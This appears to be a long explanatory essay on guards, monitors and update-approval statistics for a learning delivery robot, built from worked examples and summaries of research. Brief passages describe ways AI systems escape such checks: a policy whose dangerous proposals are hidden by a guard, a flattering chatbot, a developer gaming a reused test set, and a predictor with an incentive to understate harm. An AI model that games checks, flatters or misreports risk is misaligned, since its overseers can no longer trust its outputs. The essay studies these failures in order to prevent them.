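$$a\le B\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v}-1\right)$$

With a speed of 2 meters per second, maximum braking of 2 meters per second squared, and $\gamma=1$ per second, the limits are:

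| Distance to the curb | Margin $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | 1 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

If the policy proposes to hold its speed when it is 2 meters from the curb, the guard substitutes the nearest permitted action, braking at 1 meter per second squared. Full braking satisfies the condition whenever $h$ is not negative, so the guard always has a permitted action on the sidewalk. For more complicated machines, the hard part is finding a function that guarantees this.

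### Switching to a backup controller

The guard can also hand control to a simple, verified backup controller, a design known as the Simplex architecture. Before each step, the guard calculates where the policy's action could take the robot and checks that the backup could still keep the robot safe from there. If so, the policy acts. Otherwise the backup takes over, which is safe because the previous check showed that the backup could protect the robot from its current state.

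In this example, the robot's backup is full braking, and the guard checks the policy's proposed action every tenth of a second. At 1.3 meters from the curb, the policy proposes continuing at 2 meters per second. The guard allows this because the step would leave 1.1 meters, and the robot needs 1.0 to stop. Another step at that speed would leave only 0.9 meters, so the backup takes over and stops the robot 0.1 meters from the curb.

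The backup doesn't have to be good at deliveries, and nobody has to list all the safe states in advance. But braking is a poor backup in the middle of a road. There the backup would have to be "continue to the far side", and before the robot left the curb, the guard would have to confirm that continuing would stay safe for the whole crossing.

### When the guard's model is wrong

All of these guards depend on a model. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that developers never know the true dynamics or the true set of safe states exactly. A guard blocks harmless actions if its safe set is smaller than the true one, and lets dangerous actions through if it's larger. For example, if wet brakes deliver half the expected force, the robot needs 2 meters to stop instead of 1, so a guard that waits until the last meter to brake will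 let it roll a meter into the road.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) gives the guard several models, each with its own safety proof. A theorem prover derives two monitors from each model. One checks whether the model allows an action, and the other checks whether what happened next is consistent with the model. The system discards a model when an observation contradicts it, and takes only actions that every remaining model allows.

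The robot could start with one model for dry brakes and another for wet ones. At first it must leave 2 meters for stopping. If it brakes gently on the sidewalk and slows as much as commanded, it can discard the wet model and use the 1-meter rule. Fulton and Platzer also describe a version that prefers actions that help rule out models, like this one, as long as they are safe under every remaining model. Another version, for tasks with several stages, restores the full set of models when a new stage begins, as the robot might when it reaches the next street.

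The system provably never enters an unsafe state if one of the original models is accurate and some action is always safe under all the remaining models. If ice cuts braking to a quarter, neither of the robot's models is accurate, so this guarantee doesn't apply, and the robot might discard both models. In the published algorithm, an empty set of models places no restriction on actions, so the company would have to add a rule such as "stop and call an operator".

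Engineers can enlarge the set of models with *verification-preserving model updates*, which change a model and its proof together. One update replaces an unknown braking force with a measured value. Another adds noise to the equations of motion, widens the controller's margins to match, and adjusts the proof. A third makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. Engineers make these updates at design time because the updates take too much computation to do on the road.

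In a simulation of adaptive cruise control with an unknown error in the car's acceleration, this method had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes. An earlier method that relied on a single model had 204 more crashes. The set of models included the correct one, so the test doesn't show what happens when every model is wrong.

### Monitors for unfamiliar situations

A guard can also check for signs that its assumptions have failed. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues start from a proof that an underwater vehicle will follow a pipeline and avoid obstacles. They list the proof's assumptions, such as a limit on the error in the measured distance to an obstacle, and propose a monitor that estimates the probability that each one holds. Some assumptions matter only at certain times. For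 instance, the assumption that the vehicle never misses an obstacle is irrelevant while it has one in view. They then combine the estimates into a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe.

The estimates are hard to combine because failures often occur together. Suppose the robot has a camera and a laser scanner, and each misses 1% of cars. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same car 1 time in 10,000. In fog they may fail together, and the rate could be as high as 1 in 100. Ruchkin and colleagues make the same point about murky water, which can cause missed obstacles, false detections and wrong distances at once. Their position paper doesn't measure how often the monitors would be wrong.

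*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) tested a monitor on a system that keeps learning. The researchers trained a classifier on handwritten digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. The monitor was a second network that tries to reproduce each image, and its errors grew as the images became less like those in training. The classifier labeled all the test images correctly at rotations of 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of them at 90 to 120 degrees. An alarm at 15 degrees would therefore have correctly flagged unfamiliar images, but the classifier was still labeling them correctly. Retraining triggered by the monitor's scores improved accuracy when the rotation changed slowly, but hardly at all when it changed quickly.

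Goodman and colleagues report correlations, but a company needs two other numbers. The *miss rate* is the share of unfamiliar situations that raise no alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of familiar ones that do. Suppose 100 of the robot fleet's 20,000 monthly crossings are unfamiliar:

| Monitor setting | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Missed per month | False alarms per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
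| Relaxed | 10% | 2% | 10 | 398 |
| Strict | 1% | 15% | 1 | 2,985 |

Even with the relaxed setting, more than four fifths of the alarms are false. The miss rate is also hard to establish. By the rule of three, the company would need about 300 unfamiliar crossings without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%, and someone would have to identify those crossings without using the monitor.

### Learning that requires trying

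A guard lets the policy experiment only with actions that the guard's model already allows. To learn whether shorter gaps are safe, the company has to have a robot try one, because neither the guard nor June's log contains that information.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why learning only by trying actions can't be safe in general. One of two actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. A learner that picks the first action with probability $p$ fails with probability $p$ if that action is bad and $1-p$ if the other is, and one of these probabilities is at least a half. More computing power or a better algorithm doesn't help, because the learner has no relevant information until it has made the irreversible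 choice.

Agents that are guaranteed to become optimal eventually in every computable environment do even worse. They must keep trying everything, since an action they have neglected might turn out to be better. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes impossible for such an agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or so incapacitated that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried. The proof assumes that no course of action earns close to the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring.

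This definition of "optimal" is also strange. It compares the agent with the best policy starting from the agent's current state, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there.

The theorem applies to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. Engineers know how brakes work, so a robot can start with more knowledge than that. Positive results all depend on outside knowledge of this kind, often from a person.

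### Asking a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It asks the mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every option looks worthless in the worst case.

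Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as a collision. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, except through an action the mentor chose, is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true model $\mu$. The constant $c_E$ compares that belief with the agent's belief in a second model, which is identical except that reward drops to zero forever once $E$ happens. Both models predict the same observations until $E$ happens, so the second keeps its share of belief. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent always considers the second model, in which causing $E$ is worthless, so it does something else or asks the mentor. With $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $c_E=0.1$, a 95% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be 0.99995.

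This safety guarantee is unusual because nobody has to define $E$ for the agent. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. But the true model must be among those the agent considers, and the calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models. The theorem also covers only the first occurrence of $E$. If a robot hits a car and rewards continue afterward, the agent can rule out the model that had led it to avoid collisions.

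In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace belief over world models with a measure of similarity between situations. They assume *local generalization*, meaning that following the mentor's advice for a similar situation is almost as safe as following the advice for the current one. Using the advice for the similar situation lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. The robot could then use an operator's advice about a car 40 meters away when the next car is 41 meters away.

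Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks a mentor about a vanishing share of situations, then in the worst case its chance of avoiding catastrophe tends to zero, even if the mentor never fails. Suppose a robot makes a million crossings spread over 10,000 kinds of situation, where the right action in one kind reveals nothing about the others. If it asks about only a few kinds, it has to guess in the rest and is wrong about 500,000 times. With $L=1$, each mistake in their construction carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, so the robot's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-12.5}$, or less than 1 in 200,000.

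The situation improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. Their algorithm follows a standard learning method and asks for help whenever the situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the proposed action. For $T$ decisions in situations described by $n$ numbers, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are:

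$$\text{extra risk of catastrophe}\sim T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}},\qquad \text{questions}\sim T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}$$

The extra risk is measured relative to the mentor over the whole period, so the total tends to zero, not just the risk per decision, but it does so very slowly. With a million crossings and two inputs, distance and speed, the robot would ask the mentor for help at about 25% of the crossings, and the first formula gives an extra risk of 0.06. With ten inputs, it would ask at about 72%, and the formula gives 0.52, which is no use for a limit of one collision in 10 million crossings.

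In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this to agents that also have to earn reward and whose actions change what they meet later. They compare the agent and the mentor each on its own history, so an agent that falls into a trap gets no credit for doing its best there. By the same rough calculation, the agent would ask for help at about 10% of crossings with two inputs and 53% with ten. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it requires the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations.

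When no mentor is available, a learner can abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) presents an algorithm that experiments only where it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic. If every situation is far from anything the learner knows, it cannot begin safely. The delivery robot can abstain or wait for an operator at the curb, but not in front of an approaching car.

### Weighing harm across possible worlds

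*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard that can be used with any agent. The guard estimates how likely an action is to cause harm under each of a set of plausible theories about the world, and rejects the action if the risk is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory.

They rank the theories by their probability given the data so far. A theory counts as plausible if it has at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let $\delta$ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every moment and for every action,

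$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\;\le\;\max_{\text{plausible theories}}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory})$$

The bound holds because data generated by the true theory rarely make that theory look very improbable, so the theory stays in the plausible set. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler bound for independent data from a fixed distribution. This bound needs only one cautious theory, but it doesn't hold until the system has seen an unknown amount of data.

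Suppose the robot's guard considers three theories, each with an initial probability of one third:

| Theory about drivers on this street | Probability after the data | Risk of hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all notice the robot | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Some are distracted | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Most can't see it in this light | 1% | 1 in 10 |

For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ can be 0.016. This excludes the third theory, so the bound is 1 in 1,000 and the robot may cross. For 99% confidence, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0034. This includes the third theory, so the bound rises to 1 in 10 and the guard vetoes the crossing. A plain average over all three theories gives about 1 in 850, which is also too high. So the bound, though meant to be cautious, can be less cautious than the average when it excludes an unlikely theory that predicts a high risk.

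Bengio and colleagues tested such guards on a game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain level triggers an explosion. With a small $\alpha$, the guard rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, the agent died often. At values in between, the guard performed about as well as one that used the plain average. The limit on each action also has to account for how many actions the system will take. When the limit was 10% per action, even a guard that used the true theory allowed many deaths, because 25 actions at that risk would kill the agent 93% of the time.

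The theorem holds only if the true theory is on the list and the probabilities are calculated correctly. Bengio and colleagues say that calculating these probabilities and finding cautious theories are both open problems. They also ask how to correct for errors in a learned estimate of risk, since an agent could find unsafe actions with a low estimated risk.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address the risk that the predictor itself could be dangerous. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they propose training it so that the consequences of its predictions never serve as a reward, which would leave it no incentive to understate harm in order to influence events. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming that such predictors are rare and that training doesn't favor them. They measure safety against what an ideal reasoner would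 believe given the data, so the proof doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, such as misjudging the danger of fog when the data contain none.

### What a guard costs

**Needless vetoes.** Suppose 600 cars an hour pass at random moments, all at 30 km/h. The 24-meter rule would let the robot start 62% of the time, the 49-meter rule 37%, and the eight-second shield 26%. Most of the extra waiting is unnecessary, because few drivers are inattentive and even fewer accelerate. For agents built on language models, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that giving a guard's predictions more influence doesn't steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, the agents sometimes completed fewer tasks, and running them cost substantially more.

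**No safe fallback.** Fulton and Platzer's theorem assumes that a safe action always exists, and in the exploding game the episode ended when the guard rejected every action. A robot in the middle of a road can't end the episode. If continuing carries a 2% risk and stopping a 10% risk, a guard with a 1% limit rejects both. The 2026 proposal by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues instead compares the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining, which would let the robot continue. This only limits the damage, so the guard must also keep the robot from getting into such positions.

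**Some harms can't be expressed as a rule on states.** A guard can check distances and speeds, but "don't frighten people" has no obvious boundary in those terms. Other harms exist only across many decisions. If the fleet's robots always block the same curb ramp when a wheelchair user comes by, each stop looks harmless on its own. A guard would have had the same difficulty with OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, since a single compliment is rarely dangerous.

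**Reliance on the guard.** Alshiekh and colleagues keep the guard, which they call a shield, in place during both training and use, and they count not having to change the reward as an advantage. But if the guard silently replaces a dangerous action and the policy earns the usual reward, nothing in training makes dangerous proposals less common. Suppose the policy running in June proposes 100 dangerous crossings a month and the guard misses 1% of them because of sensor errors, so one gets through. If a later policy proposes 2,000 a month, 20 get through, even though the guard hasn't changed.

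Cursor's coding model learned a similar behavior when the company discarded invalid tool calls instead of penalizing them. The robot company can avoid this by logging every action the guard vetoes and training on it as a negative example. It can also run each new policy in the simulator with the guard switched off, and reject the update if the new policy proposes more dangerous crossings than the previous one.

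## Keeping the error rate down over many updates

A release test that wrongly approves an unacceptable update 5% of the time may be reliable enough to use once. The robot company updates its policy every month, so it will use the test 120 times in ten years. It has to limit the chance of error over the whole series and keep monitoring each version after release.

### Twelve tests a year

Suppose all twelve candidates in a year are unacceptable, each with a hard-braking rate just over the limit of 1 in 1,000. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one candidate passes is

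$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 0.46$$

This is the worst case. A candidate far above the limit would almost never pass, and a test can't wrongly approve an acceptable one.

The company can treat the 5% as an *error budget* for the whole year and give each test a twelfth of it, or 1 in 240. This method, called a Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of any wrong approval that year to at most 5%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. It requires about 1.8 times as much data for a test that allows no hard braking. Such a test needs $\ln 20/0.001$, or about 3,000 crossings, at the 5% level, and $\ln 240/0.001$, or about 5,500, at 1 in 240.

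The correction also blocks more good updates. In a test with 20,000 crossings, the company can approve a candidate with up to 12 hard brakings at the 5% level, but only up to 8 at the stricter level. A candidate with half the permitted rate would pass 79% of the time at the 5% level and 33% at the stricter level.

### Small losses that add up

A series of updates can make a policy worse even if every test result is correct, because a test must allow a small margin to reliably approve an update that is exactly as safe as the old version. If each monthly update may add 0.1 hard brakings per 1,000 crossings, a year of updates can add 1.2. A robot that started at 0.5 could exceed the limit of 1.0 with the sixth update and reach 1.7 by the end of the year.

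Researchers who study drug trials call this *bio-creep*. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) examined whether it could happen to medical software that companies update under a plan agreed with the regulator. They simulated a company that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic model and compared six rules for approving them automatically. They measured each model's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). A new version was acceptable if it was at most 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

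In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures taking turns. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. These are the average sensitivities of the final approved models over 50 runs:

| Approval rule | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
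|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | No better than chance | 71.1% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, and limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, and limit bad approvals relative to proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

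Comparing each proposal with the latest version led to bio-creep in the first simulation. The rule approved almost nine updates on average, each close to the one before, and the model lost about 7 points on both measures. Comparing proposals with the original version prevented this but worked badly in the second simulation. There, the models had improved so much that a version could lose several points and still easily beat the original.

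The last two rules did well in both simulations because a new version had to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. They also had error budgets, such as an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 rounds for one rule. These requirements slowed progress when every proposal was a large improvement. Their average sensitivity over that simulation was about 75%, compared with 77% for the rule that used only the latest version and 79% for approving everything.

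These guarantees assume that the patient population doesn't change. When the researchers made the ranking of versions shift over time, bad updates looked better at particular moments and were approved. The first of the two cautious rules ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for rules that still control errors when the data change.

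The robot company could compare every candidate with a fixed original whose error rate is 0.5 per 1,000. With a margin of 0.1, a candidate with a rate above 0.6 could pass only if the test gave a wrong result, however many updates the company had made. If a later version brought the rate down to 0.2, the company should compare new candidates with that version as well. Otherwise, later updates could raise the rate from 0.2 to 0.6 without failing a test.

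### Using the same test set again

The company could save data by replaying one fixed set of test crossings in the simulator for every candidate. But the developers learn something about that set from each result. If they keep only the changes that score well on it, later versions will increasingly fit its peculiarities, and the scores can rise even if the robot does no better on real streets.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who exploits this deliberately. The starting model was already the best possible, so none of the 50 proposed changes was acceptable. When each change was tested separately on the same 100 cases at the 10% level, with no correction, at least one inferior model passed in 75% of runs. By the end, the model had become worse at ranking positive cases above negative ones, although the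 tests indicated that it had improved.

Their remedy is first to tell the developer only whether each change passed. One result leaves two possibilities for what the developer proposes next, two results leave four, and so on, so twelve tests allow 4,095 possible candidates. If the robot company divided its 5% equally among them, a test that allowed no hard braking would need about 11,300 crossings. Twelve fresh test sets would need about 66,000 altogether, so reusing one set can save a lot of data even after this correction. But if the developer can see which crossings went badly, they can train on those crossings, and the calculation no longer holds.

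The researchers also recycle the error budget by giving an approved change's share to later tests. This doesn't raise the chance of making at least one error, because a correct approval adds no error, and after a wrong one the series already contains an error. In a simulation with 15 mostly beneficial changes, the plain correction approved two on average, and recycling increased the average to 4.5. Also accounting for the similarity between successive models increased it to up to 5.5.

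Other *reusable holdouts* add random noise to the reported scores or round them, so each score reveals less about the test set. These methods allow more detailed feedback, but Feng, Pennello and their coauthors say that they often need impractically large test sets. Fresh data avoid the problem of reusing a test set because no earlier decision could have depended on them. The robot fleet produces 20,000 new crossings a month, but good medical test sets are expensive and hard to collect.

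### A budget for an unlimited series

Dividing the budget equally works only if the company knows how many tests it will run. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a way to spread it over an endless series. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues accept statistical evidence instead of a proof. If the total budget is $\delta$, the $k$th test can receive

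$$\alpha_k=\frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These shares add up to $\delta$, because $\frac{1}{k(k+1)}=\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}$ and everything after the first term cancels. With a budget of 5%, a test that allows no hard braking needs about 3,700 crossings for the first update, 8,000 for the twelfth and 12,600 for the 120th. Failed tests also use up their shares, so the company can't preserve the budget by testing many candidates and recording only the successes.

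Under this scheme, the company will miss more and more improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated that a candidate with a small real advantage would have a 29% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, but less than a 5% chance of passing the tenth test in the series. They also proved that if there is a fixed limit on how strongly the data from one test can favor an update, the expected number of approvals is finite, even over unlimited time. A company with a single lifetime budget must therefore eventually stop updating or collect more evidence for each test.

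Such strict control may not be worthwhile when mistakes are mild. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, at least one update that brought no improvement passed in about 0.2% of runs with the shrinking shares, compared with 3% to 4% of runs with a 5% level for every test. But almost all of the difference came from updates that had no effect, and the runs with shrinking shares ended with lower performance.

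Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, therefore limit the expected *share* of approved updates that are unacceptable. Each approval lets later tests use a larger error level. They tested the method, TRUST, on agents that revise their own prompts, memory and workflows, over 30 rounds in six combinations of model and task. They compared it with a greedy rule that accepts any update with a higher score:

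| | Greedy rule | TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| Approved updates that brought no improvement | 46% | 2.8% |
| Average final gain, in percentage points | 23.6 | 24.8 |
| Average largest drop along the way, in percentage points | 5.0 | 0.05 |

Two methods that limit the chance of any wrong approval passed only three updates in total across all runs, so TRUST is much less wasteful than they are. TRUST also avoids most of the greedy rule's setbacks, though their final gains are similar.

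Its formal guarantee is weaker than these results. The researchers limited the share of unacceptable updates to 30%, and counted an update as unacceptable only if it lost at least 10 percentage points from the version it replaced, so a series of nine-point losses wouldn't violate the guarantee. The correction for reused test cases also depends on a number that nobody yet knows how to estimate from data. Even a 5% limit on the share of unacceptable updates would allow the robot company an average of 0.6 bad updates among twelve approvals, and each would be on the streets for a month.

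An update can also change the data used to judge it. For example, drivers may learn to slow down for the robot. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on the method of Wu and colleagues and makes each test stricter the more the update shifts the data. Wu and colleagues point out that this combined system has not been proved safe.

### Checking after every crossing

Once July's policy is deployed, the company will want to check its hard-braking rate continually. An ordinary 95% bound is reliable only at one moment chosen in advance. If the company recalculates it after every crossing and acts on the first bad result, the chance of a false alarm will be much higher than 5%. A 95% *anytime-valid* bound has at least a 95% chance of holding at every moment, so the company can check it as often as it likes.

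One way to construct such a bound is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the policy has become more dangerous. If June's rate was 0.5 hard brakings per 1,000 crossings, the money doubles after each hard braking and shrinks by about 0.05% after each crossing without one. If July's rate is also 0.5, the bet is fair and the average amount stays at $1. *Ville's inequality* then limits the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 to 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. If the company restores June's policy when the amount reaches $20, it will reverse a harmless update at most 5% of the time. Playing the same game against every possible rate gives a running lower bound on the true rate, because the company can rule out any rate for which the gambler has reached $20.

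If July's policy has doubled the rate to 1.0 per 1,000, the gambler needs about 17,000 crossings on average to reach $20. The whole fleet makes that many in 25 days. During that time, drivers would brake hard about 17 times, roughly eight more than under June's policy.

The 5% here limits the chance of a false alarm, not the chance of missing a danger. If the company restarts the game with each monthly version, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year can again be as high as 46%. That may be acceptable, because a false alarm only causes an unnecessary return to the old policy.

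Developers can use the same kind of bet before release. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) runs the old and new versions of an agent on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. The money grows by half when only the new version succeeds and halves when only the old one does. The new version replaces the old one if the money reaches $20, so eight wins in a row for the new version are enough. In tests where no real improvement was available, a greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and PACE accepted almost none. But the 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so it doesn't limit the error rate over a series of candidates.

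### Monitoring with few known outcomes

A company often can't afford to check every outcome. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference, which uses a few true outcomes to correct many predicted ones. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the average error since release exceeds the original error by more than a chosen tolerance.

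In one experiment, researchers gradually added noise to the images that a classifier received. The monitor saw one true label and 15 unlabeled images at each step. The average error crossed the threshold at step 600, and the monitor raised an alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the true labels took until about step 800, and one that used no true labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In a test with a language model, the error crossed the threshold at step 280 and the alarm came at about step 500. The researchers generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and stricter settings would make these delays longer.

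An average over a long period can also hide a recent change, just as Waymo's combined record could hide one bad version. The robot company should therefore restart the average with every update.

Some models adjust themselves to each new batch of data, so there is no clear moment to restart. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends running bounds to such models, and *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses bets that require few assumptions about how the data might change. However, *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that a model's adaptation can make successive monitoring scores depend on each other, which can invalidate monitors that require the order of the scores to carry no information.

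### Late outcomes and rollback

Even an anytime-valid monitor can't use an outcome before it arrives. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait a blind period. It can last days or weeks for card fraud and months or years in medicine. If the robot company learned of some injuries only through insurance claims 60 days later, the fleet would make 40,000 crossings before the first claim arrived, and the company would already have deployed two policies newer than the one that caused the injury.

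Companies often watch the inputs in the meantime, since a change in them may signal trouble. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. The monitors detected every case in which the inputs changed, but none in which only the relationship between inputs and fraud changed. The robot company would have the same problem if drivers became less attentive, because the distances and speeds in the log could look normal while crossing became more dangerous.

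An alarm also doesn't show that the update caused the problem. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), on monitoring loan-risk models, notes that a different mix of cases can change measures of a model's performance. If hard braking rises because the school holidays have ended, restoring June's policy won't help. The company can check this by keeping June's policy on some robots and comparing them with the updated robots on the same streets in the same weeks. If the decline has been gradual, the company may also need to go back several versions, because the previous one could be almost as bad.

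Sometimes the old version is no longer suitable, and the company needs a new update. In *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) automate this for a model that controls a simulated metal-printing process. When the material's behavior drifts, the system retrains a small part of the model but uses the result only if a statistical test shows that it predicts better. The method reduced violations of the process limits compared with the alternatives they tried. Waiting for more data makes such a test more reliable but leaves the outdated model in control for longer.

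### Shadow runs and staged release

In a *shadow run*, the new policy receives the same observations as the old one and proposes actions, but only the old policy controls the robot, so nobody is exposed to the new one. Solozobov describes this as standard practice at large payment processors. If the two policies disagree in only 10 of 20,000 crossings, the update can hardly add more than 10 hard brakings. If July's policy would cross 500 times where June's waits, engineers can examine those situations, but the shadow run can't show how the crossings would have ended.

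In a *staged release*, the company puts the new policy on a small share of its robots first. With a 1% release, July's policy would make 200 crossings a month. The following figures use the gambler's alarm from earlier, for a policy that doubles the hard-braking rate and for one with a severe fault:

| | Doubled rate (1 in 1,000) | Severe fault (1 in 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Average crossings needed for an alarm | 17,000 | 50 |
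| Time needed, 1% release | 7 years | 1 week |
| Time needed, full release | 25 days | 2 hours |
| Crossings before the alarm if outcomes arrive a week late, 1% release | 17,000 | 100 |
| Crossings before the alarm if outcomes arrive a week late, full release | 21,000 | 4,700 |

A staged release reduces the number of crossings that take place while the company waits for outcomes, but not the number needed to detect a fault. This makes a large difference when the fault is severe. If outcomes arrive a week late, a full release would lead to about 470 hard brakings before the alarm, compared with about 10 for a 1% release.

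A month at 1% provides almost no information about whether the rate has doubled. The company would expect 0.2 hard brakings instead of 0.1, so it would probably see none in either case. Starship, whose fleet makes 125,000 crossings a day, would detect the same change in about two weeks at 1%.

The absence of an alarm is therefore a poor reason to move from 1% to full release. The company could instead require evidence that the rate is below the limit by having the gambler bet on safety. A policy with half the limit's rate would need about 19,500 crossings on average to pass, which would take eight years at 1%. With monthly updates, the company has to rely mainly on tests before release to detect moderate increases in harm. Even a full release has far too few crossings to detect a rise in collisions promptly. If an update doubled the collision rate from one to two in 10 million, the alarm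 would take about 84 million crossings, or 350 years.

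## What developers commit to before and after release

A proof or a harm bound protects the public only if the developer has to act on it. The robot company could prove a property in June and drop it in July, or redefine hard braking after a bad month. It can make its guarantees binding by stating in advance what it will show, how it will test each update, and which results will make it stop. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and road vehicles all use such commitments, but they differ in how much they ask developers to measure.

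### A safety case for the robot

A safety case consists of a claim, the evidence for it, an argument that connects the two, and the assumptions behind the argument. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

The robot company's main claim might be that its robots cause at most one collision in 10 million crossings, on mapped crossings in one town. Its earlier argument started from the rate of hard braking and so left out drivers who never see the robot. The company can avoid that flaw by dividing collisions according to their cause:

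| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | What reopens the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guard never lets the robot start if a detected car could reach it | Proof | Cars accelerate by at most 2 m/s², and the robot clears the lane in four seconds | A car that accelerates harder, or a slower robot |
| The radar misses at most 1 car in 200,000 | 600,000 cars checked against roadside cameras, none missed | The checked streets and weather resemble those in use | A missed car, a new town, a different radar |
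| A driver whose car the radar missed hits the robot at most 1 time in 100 | 300 staged encounters, no collisions | Drivers in the trial are no more alert than usual | A near miss that the radar failed to register |
| All other causes lead to at most 1 collision in 20 million crossings | Breakdown records and simulation | The engineers have thought of the main causes | Any robot that stops in a traffic lane |

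If at most one car endangers each crossing, the collision rate is at most

$$\frac{1}{200{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{20{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

Verifying the collision limit by counting collisions would take 125 years, but this argument needs far less data. The radar can observe cars while the robot waits, so if ten cars pass for every crossing, the fleet will observe 600,000 cars in three months. The count carries over after each monthly update because the radar and the guard stay the same.

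The multiplication has a weakness, however, because heavy rain could blind the radar and the driver at once. The company therefore needs to know how often drivers avoid the robot when the radar fails. The last row is weaker still, because the engineers cannot use records of past breakdowns to show that they have thought of everything.

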